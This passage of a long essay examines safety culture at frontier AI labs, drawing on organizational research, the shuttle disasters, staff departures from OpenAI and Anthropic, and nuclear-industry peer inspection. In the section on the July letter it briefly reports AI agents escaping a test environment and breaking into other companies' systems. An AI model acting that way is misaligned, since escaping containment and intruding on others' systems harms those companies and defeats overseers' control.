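Tear tested the statistical model on data held back for the purpose, which guards against chance patterns. But a survey can't show that attachment causes people to report hazards, since being thanked for a report may make people more attached. Air traffic control is also an unusually favorable case. Loyalty to the employer rarely conflicts with concern for safety there because keeping planes apart is the organization's main job, whereas an AI lab also has a product to sell.

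### Misconduct for the employer's benefit

Employees sometimes lie to customers or shred documents to help their company rather than themselves. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) used two field studies to test the prediction that people who identify strongly with their employer do this more.

BYU Marriott's *Why Employees Do Bad Things for Companies They Love* reports that, to the researchers' surprise, identifying with a company didn't by itself predict misconduct on its behalf. It did predict misconduct among people who also believed strongly in reciprocity, the principle that an employee should repay a company's good treatment. Bingham said that very conscientious employees who like to please were much more likely to do unethical things and justify them as good for the company.

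Anthropic has made many of its employees rich. An employee who feels indebted to the company for that might work weekends on a difficult safety test, but might also play down bad results in the report.

Later research has found a modest link between identifying with an employer and misconduct for its benefit. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples totaling 8,861 people and estimated a correlation of 0.188 (likely range 0.125 to 0.251). If both traits follow a bell curve, about 56% of the more attached half of a workforce would be in the half more prone to this misconduct, compared with 44% of the less attached half. That difference is too small for a manager to identify likely offenders by looking for the most loyal staff. Length of service made no significant difference, so a lab full of recent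 recruits has no special protection.

Loyalty is also unlikely to be the main motive. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, found that this misconduct had an average correlation of 0.33 with traits and attitudes linked to self-interest and 0.09 with those linked to helping others. An employee who hides a flaw, supposedly for the company, may mostly want a bonus. At a lab that pays its staff partly in shares, an outsider could hardly tell loyalty from self-interest, and the employee might not be able to either.

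Competition seems to make the problem worse. In surveys in China and the United States, the link between identification and this kind of misconduct was stronger among people who thought their industry was highly competitive. They were also more likely to find excuses for it.

*Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harms of identification, describes an extreme called over-identification, in which a person's needs come to depend almost entirely on belonging to the organization. Such a person may suppress disagreement and support unethical acts. An AI researcher whose friends, savings and sense of purpose all come from one lab would be at some risk of this. If they decided the lab was doing harm, they could lose all three.

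### Does doing good excuse doing wrong?

Moral licensing is a proposed effect in which doing something good makes people feel freer to do something bad. In the original demonstration, people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. If the effect is real, staff who see working at a careful lab as a good deed might let themselves skip a tedious test.

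List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, looked for the effect in paid work. They hired more than 1,500 people and told some of them about the firm's charitable giving. When the firm introduced its charitable program, 24% more workers shirked their main duties. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, point out that in an earlier version of the study, the result was statistically significant only when workers were told that the firm donated "on behalf of" them. That would fit licensing, since the workers could take some credit for the donation, but it also means the result depended on one phrase.

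Burbano and Chiles ran a similar experiment and found the opposite. They hired online workers to make market research calls and secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls the workers had made. Workers who heard about the employer's good works misreported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, and workers who signed an honor code misreported 0.54 fewer. Neither measure reduced false claims for bonuses. In their separate survey of about 200 full-time employees, people said they would feel worse about lying to an employer that did good, provided they believed it really did.

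Burbano and Chiles's finding offers only limited reassurance about safety, because both experiments measured cheating against the employer. Cheating on a lab's behalf is a greater danger to its neighbors and customers, and a sense of obligation could make it more common even while reducing cheating against the lab. An engineer who admires the lab might log their hours honestly but still leave an awkward result out of a report to the government.

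Moral licensing in general has done badly in replications. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) found a small to moderate effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but the effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect* had already reported three failed replications, the largest with 940 participants. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the estimate fell to 0.18 by one method and −0.05 by another.

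Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated randomly chosen studies from the literature with samples 2.5 times the original size. Of the 25 findings they retested, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the retests, only 8% showed licensing, while 72% showed no effect and 20% showed the reverse, with good behavior leading to more good behavior.

All of those replications took place online, which may matter. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about half a standard deviation when other people were watching and almost exactly zero when nobody was. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this comparison isn't conclusive. *Influences of past moral behavior* (2024) found that licensing was reliable only in studies that gave people a chance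 to do something bad, rather than just to do less good.

If moral licensing depends on being watched, it works through reputation rather than conscience. People who have shown others that they are good can commit a small lapse without looking bad. There is little support for the popular idea that a good self-image leads people to excuse their own bad acts. It is more plausible that journalists, officials and new recruits are more lenient toward a lab with a reputation for caution than toward one with a bad reputation, and that the cautious lab learns to rely on this.

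### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's staff had a famous mission and a reputation for excellence, and the agency still lost two space shuttles with everyone on board.

The first shuttle loss, that of Challenger, began with rubber seals called O-rings, which kept hot gas from escaping at the joints between segments of the booster rockets. On some flights the joints behaved in ways the design didn't allow for. Engineers couldn't monitor the seals during a flight, so they examined them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and tried fixes such as adding heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

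In the hours before *Challenger*'s launch on January 28, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. They had some data from earlier flights, but not enough to persuade NASA's managers. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Hot gas blew past an O-ring, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

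A presidential commission found that NASA had required the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe. The commission called NASA's safety system "silent" and thought the people who made the final decision would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought this was a case of "amoral, calculating managers" who broke the rules. When she read the original records, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and followed it consistently. She called what happened the normalization of deviance. An odd result leads to a repair and a safe flight, which makes the next odd result look normal, so the standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

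A run of safe flights can reassure people more than it should. The shuttle flew 24 times before *Challenger* without a loss. Counting *Columbia*'s last flight, two of the first 113 flights ended in the loss of the shuttle, or about one in 56. At that rate, there was a 65% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely. The clean record before *Challenger* was therefore almost no evidence that the shuttle was safe enough to carry a schoolteacher.

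NASA then redesigned the joint, moved management of the program to headquarters and appointed new directors at three of its centers. It also created a central safety office, but did not give it the direct authority over safety that the commission had recommended. Over the decade before the second accident, the shuttle program's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power. In September 2001 a senior official testified that NASA had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

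In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), judged that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

The board traced that culture to the Apollo program. Landing people on the moon had given NASA a "can-do" attitude, including great persistence with problems that seemed impossible. It had also given the agency an image of itself as a "perfect place", which kept employees from seeing that it had never been perfect. According to the blog Behind the Black, the board listed "self deception, introversion, and a diminished curiosity" among the results.

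NASA's officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), another chapter of the board's report, says this did not reflect reality. Safety staff often accepted critical risks without numbers or even a reasoned argument to justify doing so. The officials may have been sincere, which would make the case more worrying for an AI lab whose leaders say the same.

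The board's report also gives evidence against the idea that culture depends mainly on particular people. It describes culture as a force that survives reorganizations and the departure of key personnel, and NASA's old habits had returned under new directors. Schneider could reply that most of the other staff had stayed, and that they chose and trained the newcomers. But Thiokol's engineers saw the danger and spoke up before *Challenger*. Hiring more people like them would have helped only if managers had been more willing to act on incomplete evidence.

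Money and politics may also explain much of this. The board blamed Congress and the White House as well as NASA, and tight schedules would have strained even a more modest agency. The board's agreement with Vaughan's account of *Challenger* is also not fully independent, because she joined the investigation as a researcher and wrote one of the report's chapters, according to her *NASA Revisited*. The strongest argument for the board's view is that the same three problems were present before both accidents: too little concern about odd results, a silent safety program and schedule pressure.

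### Labs that see themselves as the careful ones

No known published study has measured any of these effects inside a frontier AI lab, including whether the most attached employees report more problems or fewer. Applying this research to labs therefore requires some guesswork.

A lab could normalize deviance without anyone being careless. Its researchers might set a limit on how much help a model may give with a cyberattack, then find that a new model exceeds it. They correctly conclude that the test was too easy. They write a harder one, the model stays under the limit, and the lab releases it without any disaster. When the next model exceeds the limit even on the harder test, the staff have already seen such a result turn out not to matter. Each step can be good science, just as NASA's repairs were reasonable engineering. The warning sign would be that every correction to the tests permits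 a release.

When Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do its researchers' jobs stopped being informative, the company relied mainly on a small staff survey. The survey may have been the best evidence available, but people inside a company known for caution could easily trust it more than they would trust the same survey at xAI or Meta.

An organization's image of itself as careful can also help safety. The Port Authority's staff looked for a more humane policy on homelessness once the old one threatened their belief that they were ethical. A junior researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI can likewise ask in a meeting how a rushed release fits the company's stated mission, and colleagues would find the question hard to dismiss. It would carry less weight at a lab that didn't claim to be careful.

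Staff's self-image helps safety when they treat it as a standard they could fail to meet, but it does harm when they assume a particular model is reasonably safe to release because people like them approved it. NASA's staff seem to have slipped from the first attitude to the second after the moon landings, when the agency's success became part of the reason for trusting it.

### "If we don't build it, someone less careful will"

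People at AI labs often defend their work by saying that someone less careful would otherwise do it. Altman made a version of this argument before OpenAI existed. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he wrote that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. In full, the argument needs four premises:

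1. Other companies will build very powerful AI even if this lab doesn't.
2. Those companies would be less careful than this lab.
3. This lab will stay more careful while it competes with them.
4. The lab's care will reduce the danger by more than its competition increases it.

If all four claims are true, the lab makes the world safer by building. The first is the hardest to check because it concerns a world without the lab. It is fairly safe to assume over a year or two, since several well-funded companies are building similar models, but much less certain over twenty years, when governments could act. It also becomes truer as more people believe it, because each lab that joins for this reason gives the others another rival to cite.

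Outsiders can check part of the second premise by comparing what labs publish about their tests, safeguards and accidents. The premise can hold for a lab that is only slightly more careful than another, even if its own standards are very low. In a ranking of five labs by how careful they are, the top four could truthfully say that another lab is less careful.

The third premise can be checked against whether labs keep, change or break their promises, and the record so far is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have each made their commitments depend more on what rivals do. Both still have safety policies, but a lab can't count on staying far ahead of its rivals if its standards depend on theirs.

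The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, as a simple example shows. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful lab stays out. If the lab competes, it has a 30% chance of building the decisive system first, with a 5% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise a rival builds it first, and the risk is still 10%. The overall risk if the lab competes is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.5%, so competing has reduced the risk.

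But a strong new competitor may make its rivals hurry. If their risk rises from 10% to 13%, the overall risk becomes 10.6%, and the lab has done harm even though it was by far the most careful. The lab increases the overall risk if its rivals' risk rises above about 12.1%, or above 11.3% if the race also raises the lab's own risk from 5% to 7%. These figures are made up, and nobody can measure the real ones to within a few points, so reasonable people can accept the first three premises and still disagree about whether to build.

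Researchers could narrow the range by studying whether rivals release their own models earlier than planned after a lab announces a new one, and whether they copy its safeguards. If independent evidence confirmed Amodei's claim that rivals take an interest in Anthropic's practices, the claim would support the fourth premise.

The argument for continuing can be both sound and self-serving. A dentist who recommends a crown may be right about the tooth, but also earns money from the crown. A patient can trust the dentist's honesty and still want a second opinion from one who won't do the work. Lab employees have a similar conflict of interest, because their salaries, shares and interesting jobs depend on the conclusion. People in that position tend to look harder for faults in the case for stopping than in the case for continuing.

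Critics add that a lab could always use this argument to justify continuing. There will nearly always be a less careful company, and the more dangerous AI gets, the more urgent it seems to build it first. They also point out that when everyone reasons this way, more labs can end up in the race. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google, Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI's judgment, and now three large labs are racing where there might have been one. Each lab could be right that dropping out by itself would achieve little, even though all of them would be safer if they slowed down together.

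The labs can accept that last point. They reply that it is a reason for rules that bind every company, and that a lab without leading models would have less influence over those rules and less to contribute to safety research. They can also say that having a motive to believe a premise doesn't show whether the premise is true, and that some of them have given up money to be cautious. Anthropic, for example, held back its chatbot in 2022, though this didn't stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT.

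That episode is about the best real evidence on the argument, and it partly supports each side. It shows that a lab can make a real sacrifice to act on its fears, but that one lab's restraint may not delay the technology for long. But Anthropic was then a small company with no product to lose. A lab could show that it still takes the argument seriously by stating publicly, before its next model is ready, what evidence would convince it that its participation was making the race more dangerous.

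## Who raises concerns, and who leaves

An employee who stops believing a lab's reasons for building AI can leave, or can complain and try to change things. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, his 1970 book about how people react when an organization gets worse. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving as soon as they could. It gives their complaints time to have an effect, although a loyal person may also stay and say nothing.

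Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, whose service stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. A lab could likewise lose its best critics if the engineers who care most about testing can easily move to a more careful company. Its managers may then wrongly take the lack of complaints to mean that staff are content.

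The possibility that an employee will leave can also give their concerns more weight, because a manager has more reason to listen if losing that person would hurt.

### Evaporative cooling

In a 2007 essay on the "evaporative cooling" of group beliefs, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that when something shakes a group's beliefs, the most doubtful members can leave first, and they were the ones restraining those who remain. He compared this to a trapped gas, which gets colder as the fastest atoms escape and take more than their share of the energy with them. One of his examples was a 1950s cult that had expected a flying saucer to arrive.

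Suppose the ten people who decide on a lab's launches score 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 out of 10 for readiness to delay one. The average is 5.3. If the two most cautious people quit, the average falls to 4.5. The person who scored 7 hasn't changed their mind, but is now the most cautious of those left and 2.5 points above the average instead of 1.7. If Yudkowsky is right, that person may well be the next to leave.

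The essay relies on analogy and anecdote. The workplace studies of attrition conflict with one another, and they didn't measure beliefs about danger. Employers also replace people who leave, whereas gas that escapes a trap isn't replaced, and a respected colleague's resignation could make those who stay more worried. A proper test would survey the same lab employees before and after a wave of resignations, but no such survey is known.

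### OpenAI in 2024

The closest thing to a test case is OpenAI, which lost many safety researchers in 2024. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike resigned in May, and Leike complained about "shiny products". They had led the Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team, and according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Fortune later reported that the team never got the 20% of computing power it was promised.

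The best-known figure for that year's losses came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI and about 16 of them were left. The count excluded people who worked on the safety of existing models. The loss was 47%, or "nearly half", which Obsolete later reported as "more than half". This is one critic's count, but OpenAI gave no other figure when it replied that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

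He described the exodus as "people sort of individually giving up", though he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. He also warned of groupthink among those who remained, because the majority's opinion and people's incentives determine what seems reasonable inside a company. His account closely matches evaporative cooling, but he had already left when he gave it.

OpenAI's growth also diluted the group. The company had about 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 by October 2024. Thirty people are 3.9% of 770 but 1.8% of 1,700, so growth alone would have more than halved their share. The departures nearly halved it again, to 0.9%. The dates don't match exactly, and Kokotajlo's figure doesn't count anyone hired as a replacement.

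Most of the people who left and whose later jobs are known stayed in the industry. Goldman named ten people besides Kokotajlo. At least five of them signed the July 2026 letter as employees of other AI companies, according to Willison (2026) and a copy of the list of signers in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Three of the five were at Anthropic or had signed under its name.

Employees who left were not always free to say why. Just after Leike resigned, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements or lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). For many, this was most of their pay. The practice went back to at least 2019 and became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision.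 Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

People can still leave under such an agreement, but the public can't learn why. So the lack of complaints from people who left OpenAI before 2024 is almost no evidence that they were satisfied.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter in June 2024 titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who criticize them over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and to support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes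 have failed.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left that October on better terms. He said he wanted to publish more freely, and OpenAI offered to support his work. In his farewell message he wrote that some colleagues were sad to lose someone who was willing to raise concerns. He replied that people almost always overestimate how much speaking up will hurt them. That may be true, though speaking up was probably easier for a senior adviser than for a new engineer. It is also a bad sign if a company of 1,700 people depends on a few of them to ask awkward questions.

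### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on February 9, 2026, the same day that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic. Both explained themselves publicly, in very different ways.

Hitzig had spent two years working on how OpenAI built and priced its models, and on early safety policies. In a New York Times essay, reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next, she objected to OpenAI's plan to show ads in ChatGPT. She wrote that users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and she worried that ad revenue would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules later. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first version to follow the company's published principles. She also wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

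Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprints his letter in full. In it, he praised his colleagues' integrity and kindness. He also wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. He gave no example. He described several connected global crises and said he hoped to study poetry.

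Outsiders can check Hitzig's prediction by seeing whether OpenAI loosens its advertising rules. Sharma had worked on internal transparency, so he was well placed to notice the kind of pressure he described, but nobody can check his remark without knowing what he saw.

Hawley reports three other departures from Anthropic around the same time. Two researchers left to start something new. The third, Dylan Scandinaro, left its safety staff to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, saying there was a lot of work to do and little time. Counting departures alone would make all four look like bad signs for Anthropic, even though Scandinaro left for another safety job.

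### The July letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

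The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Akrolsmir's copy of the list, from July 28, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison reported that the total had reached 1,324 by early August. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Mowshowitz also notes that SpaceX, which now includes xAI, was conspicuously missing.

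Anthropic's higher share could mean that its staff are more worried. It could also mean that people sign more readily when their chief executive has signed, or that the other two companies employ more people who have little to do with training models. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy or thought the letter too weak.

The signers disagreed about what should happen next. One OpenAI researcher wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development halted, called the statement "softpedaling". Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it because it let more people sign.

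OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman also said companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development", though he was talking about the July incident. The letter asked the government to act, not the employers, so signing it was much easier than telling one's own manager that next week's launch should wait. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 first-day signers (24%) kept their names private.

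A public letter can also correct mistaken guesses about what colleagues think. In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter, about military uses of AI. It said the government was trying to divide the companies, and "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). An engineer who has seen 330 colleagues sign a statement about losing control of AI has less reason to feel alone in raising that concern.

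### One leaves and one stays

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. He had helped train models there and, before that, at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and that he was leaving the industry.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Coxon quit, while Hubinger agreed about the danger but stayed and spoke publicly, so a resignation doesn't show that the person who quit was more worried than those who stayed.

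Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to force it to cut corners later. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but his resignation is hardly evidence that Anthropic had already done anything wrong.

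Coxon's post had more than 115 million views. American lawmakers called for new rules within two days (BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026)). Two days after that, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported Amodei's argument that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei had already signed the July letter, so Coxon may have affected only the timing of Amodei's argument.

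### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang was a program manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the inquiry into the July incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depended on (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 9 it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and it told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the firings to the July incident or to contact with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement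 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In these statements OpenAI didn't say what any of the three had done.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak said that his job was to communicate with METR, and that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he did so. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to end it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. All three denied leaking to the news site The Information.

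Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what OpenAI's rules were at the time, what its investigation found, and whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. The researchers have reputations to protect, and OpenAI has an interest in not appearing to punish safety work. Employers also often avoid discussing individual staff in public.

The researchers warned that the firings were making former colleagues afraid to speak, because nobody knew what could get them fired. This could happen even if OpenAI's charge is fair. Staff who don't know which act got three people fired may avoid many harmless ones, such as answering an evaluator's question promptly. But a lab can't ignore real breaches either, because excusing safety staff from its confidentiality rules would soon give it a good reason to tell them less.

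OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing the three people if it stated exactly what employees may share with outside evaluators. The researchers asked for this, and also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor. Comparing how many concerns staff raised, and how often they were in contact with evaluators, in the months before and after October 1 would show whether the warning was right.

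### What a departure can show

A safety researcher may leave because the lab ignores warnings or because another employer made a better offer. A public resignation may even reflect well on a lab if it hires people with strong principles and doesn't try to silence them when they leave.

Suppose that in a given year, 60% of labs with a poor safety culture and 40% of labs with a good one lose an employee who complains publicly. An observer who thought a particular lab was equally likely to have either culture should, after such a departure, raise their estimate of the chance that its culture is poor from 50% to 60%. These figures are invented, but the change will be small whenever good labs also have public resignations fairly often.

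It would be more useful to compare how quickly safety staff leave with how quickly engineers with similar pay and experience do. A rising share price affects everyone at a lab, so general turnover can't explain why safety staff would leave much faster. OpenAI's 2024 losses look unusual in this respect. Kokotajlo's group lost nearly half its members in about eight months, whereas OpenAI later lost about a third of its recent recruits over two years. However, these are different groups and periods, and rivals may have been making safety researchers especially good offers. Ruling that out would require data on where people went and what they earned there. If most took a pay cut, better offers probably don't explain their departures.

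An outside reviewer could use the lab's own records to tell a poor culture from an open one. For each person who left, the reviewer could look up which concerns they had raised, who answered and whether anything changed. A lab that tolerates disagreement should have many recorded objections, some of them successful, from people who stayed and later got promoted. A lab with few objections and many departures has probably taught its staff that speaking up is pointless. Interviews with former staff would also help, if someone other than the employer conducted them, because people who want a good reference may not tell their old manager the truth.

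Someone deciding whether to resign publicly also has to consider how it will affect who applies next. Obsolete points out that a public warning puts pressure on a lab but discourages other careful people from joining it. That does little harm if the lab's managers would never have listened to them, but if the managers might have, the warning could leave the lab with fewer people who would repeat it.

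### Are employees the last defense?

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that technical staff are society's first and last line of defense against AI's dangers. Very few people can advance the most capable models, so labs need to keep them. They understand the technology, can act faster than governments, and often care more about ethics than their bosses. The essay proposes that staff use this power to win elected seats on company boards or a formal right to advise executives.

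Powerful employees don't necessarily make a lab more cautious. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, many of them threatening to leave, and he was back within days. The employees used their power to reverse a decision by the people who were supposed to control the company, and three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

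The essay also says that employees have less incentive than executives to maximize the share price regardless of the consequences. That is harder to believe of Anthropic's employees, many of whom have become rich from the company's shares.

Safety staff have the least bargaining power, because losing the people who test models might bring the next release forward, whereas losing the people who train them would delay it. Coxon trained models, and the three people OpenAI fired tested them. Coxon left alone, though, so his exit probably didn't delay anything. The Brookings essay concedes that no single employee may be able to stop a release, and that others with similar ideas often replace those who resign.

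Employees can fairly be called the "first line of defense" because they see worrying test results before anyone else. They can be the last line only if nobody outside the company has the power to act, in which case the public depends on people the company can fire. Employees' bargaining power may also be shrinking. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so a threat by ordinary engineers to stop work would probably worry the company less than it would have in 2023.

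## What professional bodies, rules and incentives do that hiring cannot

Workers at a nuclear plant are also the first to see problems, but other companies send people to look for problems too. American plants have worked this way since 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran the country's reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, they incorporated it before the presidential commission on the accident released its final report.

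### How nuclear operators inspect one another

INPO visits each plant every couple of years. Its teams, which include experienced operators on loan from other plants, watch people work in the control room and the workshops. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not make the grades public, but the companies' chief executives learn one another's at a yearly meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. INPO also monitors plants between visits, as one of its executives explains in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026).

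INPO also accredits plants' training and analyzes accidents and near misses so that other plants can learn from them. Its board consists of utility executives, who might go easy on utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a partial remedy, an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry.

The companies had a selfish reason to be strict. The federal Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of a serious accident at any plant. Devanney points out in a newsletter on nuclear power that they in effect insure one another, and adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A single insurer covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020), so a badly run plant can't easily switch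 to a more lenient insurer.

Another meltdown might also have led the public to demand that every plant close. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. The NRC likewise says INPO has unusual authority over its members because they recognize that any one utility's actions affect all the others.

INPO also spread an idea of what a good plant worker is. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and he and other veterans of Rickover's program brought that program's habits to companies that had often run reactors much like coal plants. INPO's guidance described a "nuclear professional" as someone who feels personally responsible for the reactor core and considers it in every decision. The visits probably did as much as the guidance to spread this idea. An operator from Ohio who spends two weeks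 watching a crew in Georgia learns which habits other good operators consider sloppy and takes that knowledge back to their own plant.

No company could have done this through its own hiring. A utility could choose its own staff carefully, but it had no say over who worked at another utility's plant, where an accident would hurt both companies.

### Why INPO needed a regulator

INPO could embarrass a company but had no power to close its plant. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. While the reactors were idle and losing money, INPO told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and its two top executives soon left.

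The American chemical industry's self-regulation program, Responsible Care, at first had no outside inspections and no real penalties. In 2000 the researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than companies that hadn't joined.

Devanney credits INPO rather than the NRC, whose inspectors he calls "inept, paperwork pushers". He may be right about who inspects better, but INPO's members always knew that a regulator could close their plants. The two also work together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Ninth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022).

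American power reactors ran for roughly 500 reactor-years before the Three Mile Island meltdown and have run for more than 4,000 since without another. If the rate had stayed at one meltdown per 500 reactor-years, about eight more would have been expected, and avoiding them all by luck would have been very unlikely. But the earlier rate is estimated from a single accident and may have been much lower. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and plants improved their equipment, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

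### Robinson's case for copying nuclear power

David Robinson thinks AI labs should learn from this industry. He resigned from OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay that *The Atlantic* published on October 3. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes him as the former leader of transparency work on the safety team. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, which is its policy on dangerous abilities, and he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches.

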